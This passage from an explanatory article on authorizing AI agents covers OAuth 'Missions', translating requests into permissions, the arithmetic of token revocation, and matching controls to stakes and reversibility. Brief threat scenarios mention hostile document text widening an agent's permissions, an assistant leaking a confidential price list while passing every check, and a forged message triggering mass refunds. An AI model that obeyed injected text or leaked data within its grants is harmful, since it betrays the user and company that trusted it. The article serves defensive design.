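The second objection seems harder to answer. Somebody or something has to translate what a person wants into permissions that a machine can check. In McGuinness's example, "Schedule a meeting with the engineering team" might require only writing to a calendar and sending invitations, or it might also require reading everyone's calendar, booking a room and updating the customer database. A language model doing the translation could produce a different list of permissions each time, and hostile text in a document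 could make the list longer. Maya is supposed to catch mistakes when she approves the list, but a list precise enough for a machine may be too detailed for her to judge.

The July draft leaves this translation to each server's policy, so two servers may derive different permissions from the same request. McGuinness recommends that the software propose specific permissions and that the server only remove some of them. This makes the result easier to reproduce and check, but whoever writes the proposal then has the hard task of translating the request into permissions.

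The third objection is that the server doesn't see what the agent does between approval and renewal. The July draft has the same limit. If a Mission allows an assistant to read a confidential price list and to write to suppliers, the assistant can email them the prices and still pass every check. McGuinness similarly argues in *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction* that when an agent resumes work after a restart, the surviving session doesn't show that the approved task still stands.

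Strict limits can also encourage overly broad requests for access. An agent approved for calendar, email and customer records might find a scheduling tool that also needs document storage, and would have to stop and ask for permission. If this happened often, vendors would start by asking for everything the agent might conceivably need.

McGuinness offers two alternatives. The first is a separate Mission Authority Service, which would hold the approved tasks for OAuth servers, job schedulers and other tools to consult. The people who understand the work could run it, and it could keep working after a move from OAuth to another protocol such as Hardt's AAuth. But it would be another system that has to stay available, and it would have the same translation problem.

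The second option is to give agents almost no lasting authority, so that each step would need its own credential and often its own approval. McGuinness thinks this could suit regulated work, irreversible actions, and companies that don't yet know how their agents behave. It avoids stale grants almost entirely, but a person asked for 40 approvals a day would start approving out of habit.

Despite the critique, Missions may still be a reasonable choice for a company that already depends on OAuth, because an end date and a way to stop a whole task are useful even if the translation is crude.

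### Ending access, and how long it takes

All four designs need a way to stop an agent early, because an access token can keep working after the user disconnects the agent. If Maya disconnects the assistant when its token has 60 minutes left, and the assistant makes 10 calls a minute, it could still make up to 600 calls.

The simplest of the three main ways to shorten this delay is to issue shorter-lived tokens. The sample token in the Mission draft lasts five minutes, which would allow at most 50 more calls. But the agent has to renew it twelve times as often as a one-hour token, and if the authorization server fails, the agent stops within five minutes.

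With introspection, the service checks with the authorization server whether a token is still valid. If the mail service checks on every call, a revocation takes effect almost at once, but the authorization server has to handle 600 checks an hour for this one assistant. The checks also expose the timing of the assistant's actions to that server. Many services would reuse a result for a short time to reduce the load, which would delay revocation somewhat.

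With Shared Signals, a set of standards from the OpenID Foundation, the authorization server sends services an event when something changes, such as when a session ends or a password is replaced, so they don't have to keep checking. Both sides must set up the connection beforehand, and the receiving service has to determine which tokens the event affects.

| How the mail service learns of the revocation | Most calls afterwards, at 10 a minute | What it costs |
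|---|---|---|
| It waits for a token with 60 minutes left to expire | 600 | Nothing extra |
| It waits for a token with 5 minutes left to expire | 50 | Frequent renewals |
| It introspects and reuses each answer for a minute | 10 | About 60 queries an hour |
| It introspects on every call | Any call already in progress | 600 queries an hour |
| It receives an event after 30 seconds | 5 | A connection between the two systems |

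If an event never arrives, the service keeps accepting the token until it expires. This matters more when the provider has made its tokens last longer because it relies on events. Under Microsoft's continuous access evaluation, for example, tokens can last up to 28 hours and some events can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. At 10 calls a minute, a 15-minute delay would allow 150 calls, while a missed event could allow 16,800 over the token's 28 hours.

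With Missions, Maya or an administrator can revoke the whole task by its identifier without having any of its tokens. If the mail service introspects a token after that, the server can report that the Mission has ended, not just that the token is invalid. The usual delay still applies to services that don't check. In the basic design, the server doesn't announce the change, but a companion specification defines Shared Signals events for it.

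Revocation takes longer when helpers or other companies are involved. If the assistant has passed its authority to the order tool, and the order tool has obtained a token from the supplier's server, Maya's server can't cancel that token directly. The supplier has to learn of the revocation and cancel the token itself. An administrator who needs to stop a malfunctioning agent should therefore shut down the running program as well as revoke its grant.

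None of these methods reverses what the agent has already done. If the assistant cancels the order in the first six seconds, the order stays cancelled even if the remaining 599 calls fail.

### Choosing by stakes and reversibility

A good starting point for choosing a design is to ask how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it, which are two of the questions in the test for old permission described earlier.

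| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | A standing grant with regular reconfirmation | A signed mandate or a Mission, with an end date and a limit on the total |
| **High stakes** | Step-up approval, or a signed mandate followed by a waiting period | Step-up approval on a separate device every time, or no agent access |

Maya could keep a standing grant for her calendar and reconfirm it once or twice a year. A Mission would suit the trade fair, since that job has a natural end and a known set of suppliers. For a part that might come back into stock while she is away, she could sign a mandate for one purchase of up to $400.

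Cancelling an order belongs in the bottom row. If the supplier will reinstate it within a day, a prompt on Maya's phone and a prompt receipt should be enough. If the cancellation is final, the prompt should also show the agreed delivery date and where the assistant found it. The assistant should not be able to send payroll files outside the company, even with Maya's fingerprint.

How quickly a revocation takes effect should follow the same pattern. An hour's delay hardly matters for a calendar that Maya can correct, but a service that releases money or confidential files should check the current permission before each release, even if that makes every request slower.

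Small actions also need a combined limit. A $20 refund is cheap and easy to reverse, so a company might reasonably let an agent issue one without asking. But if a forged message triggers 600 of them, the company loses $12,000 without anyone seeing a prompt, because each refund is below the approval threshold. A daily limit of $200 would stop the agent after the tenth refund until a person decided whether to allow more.
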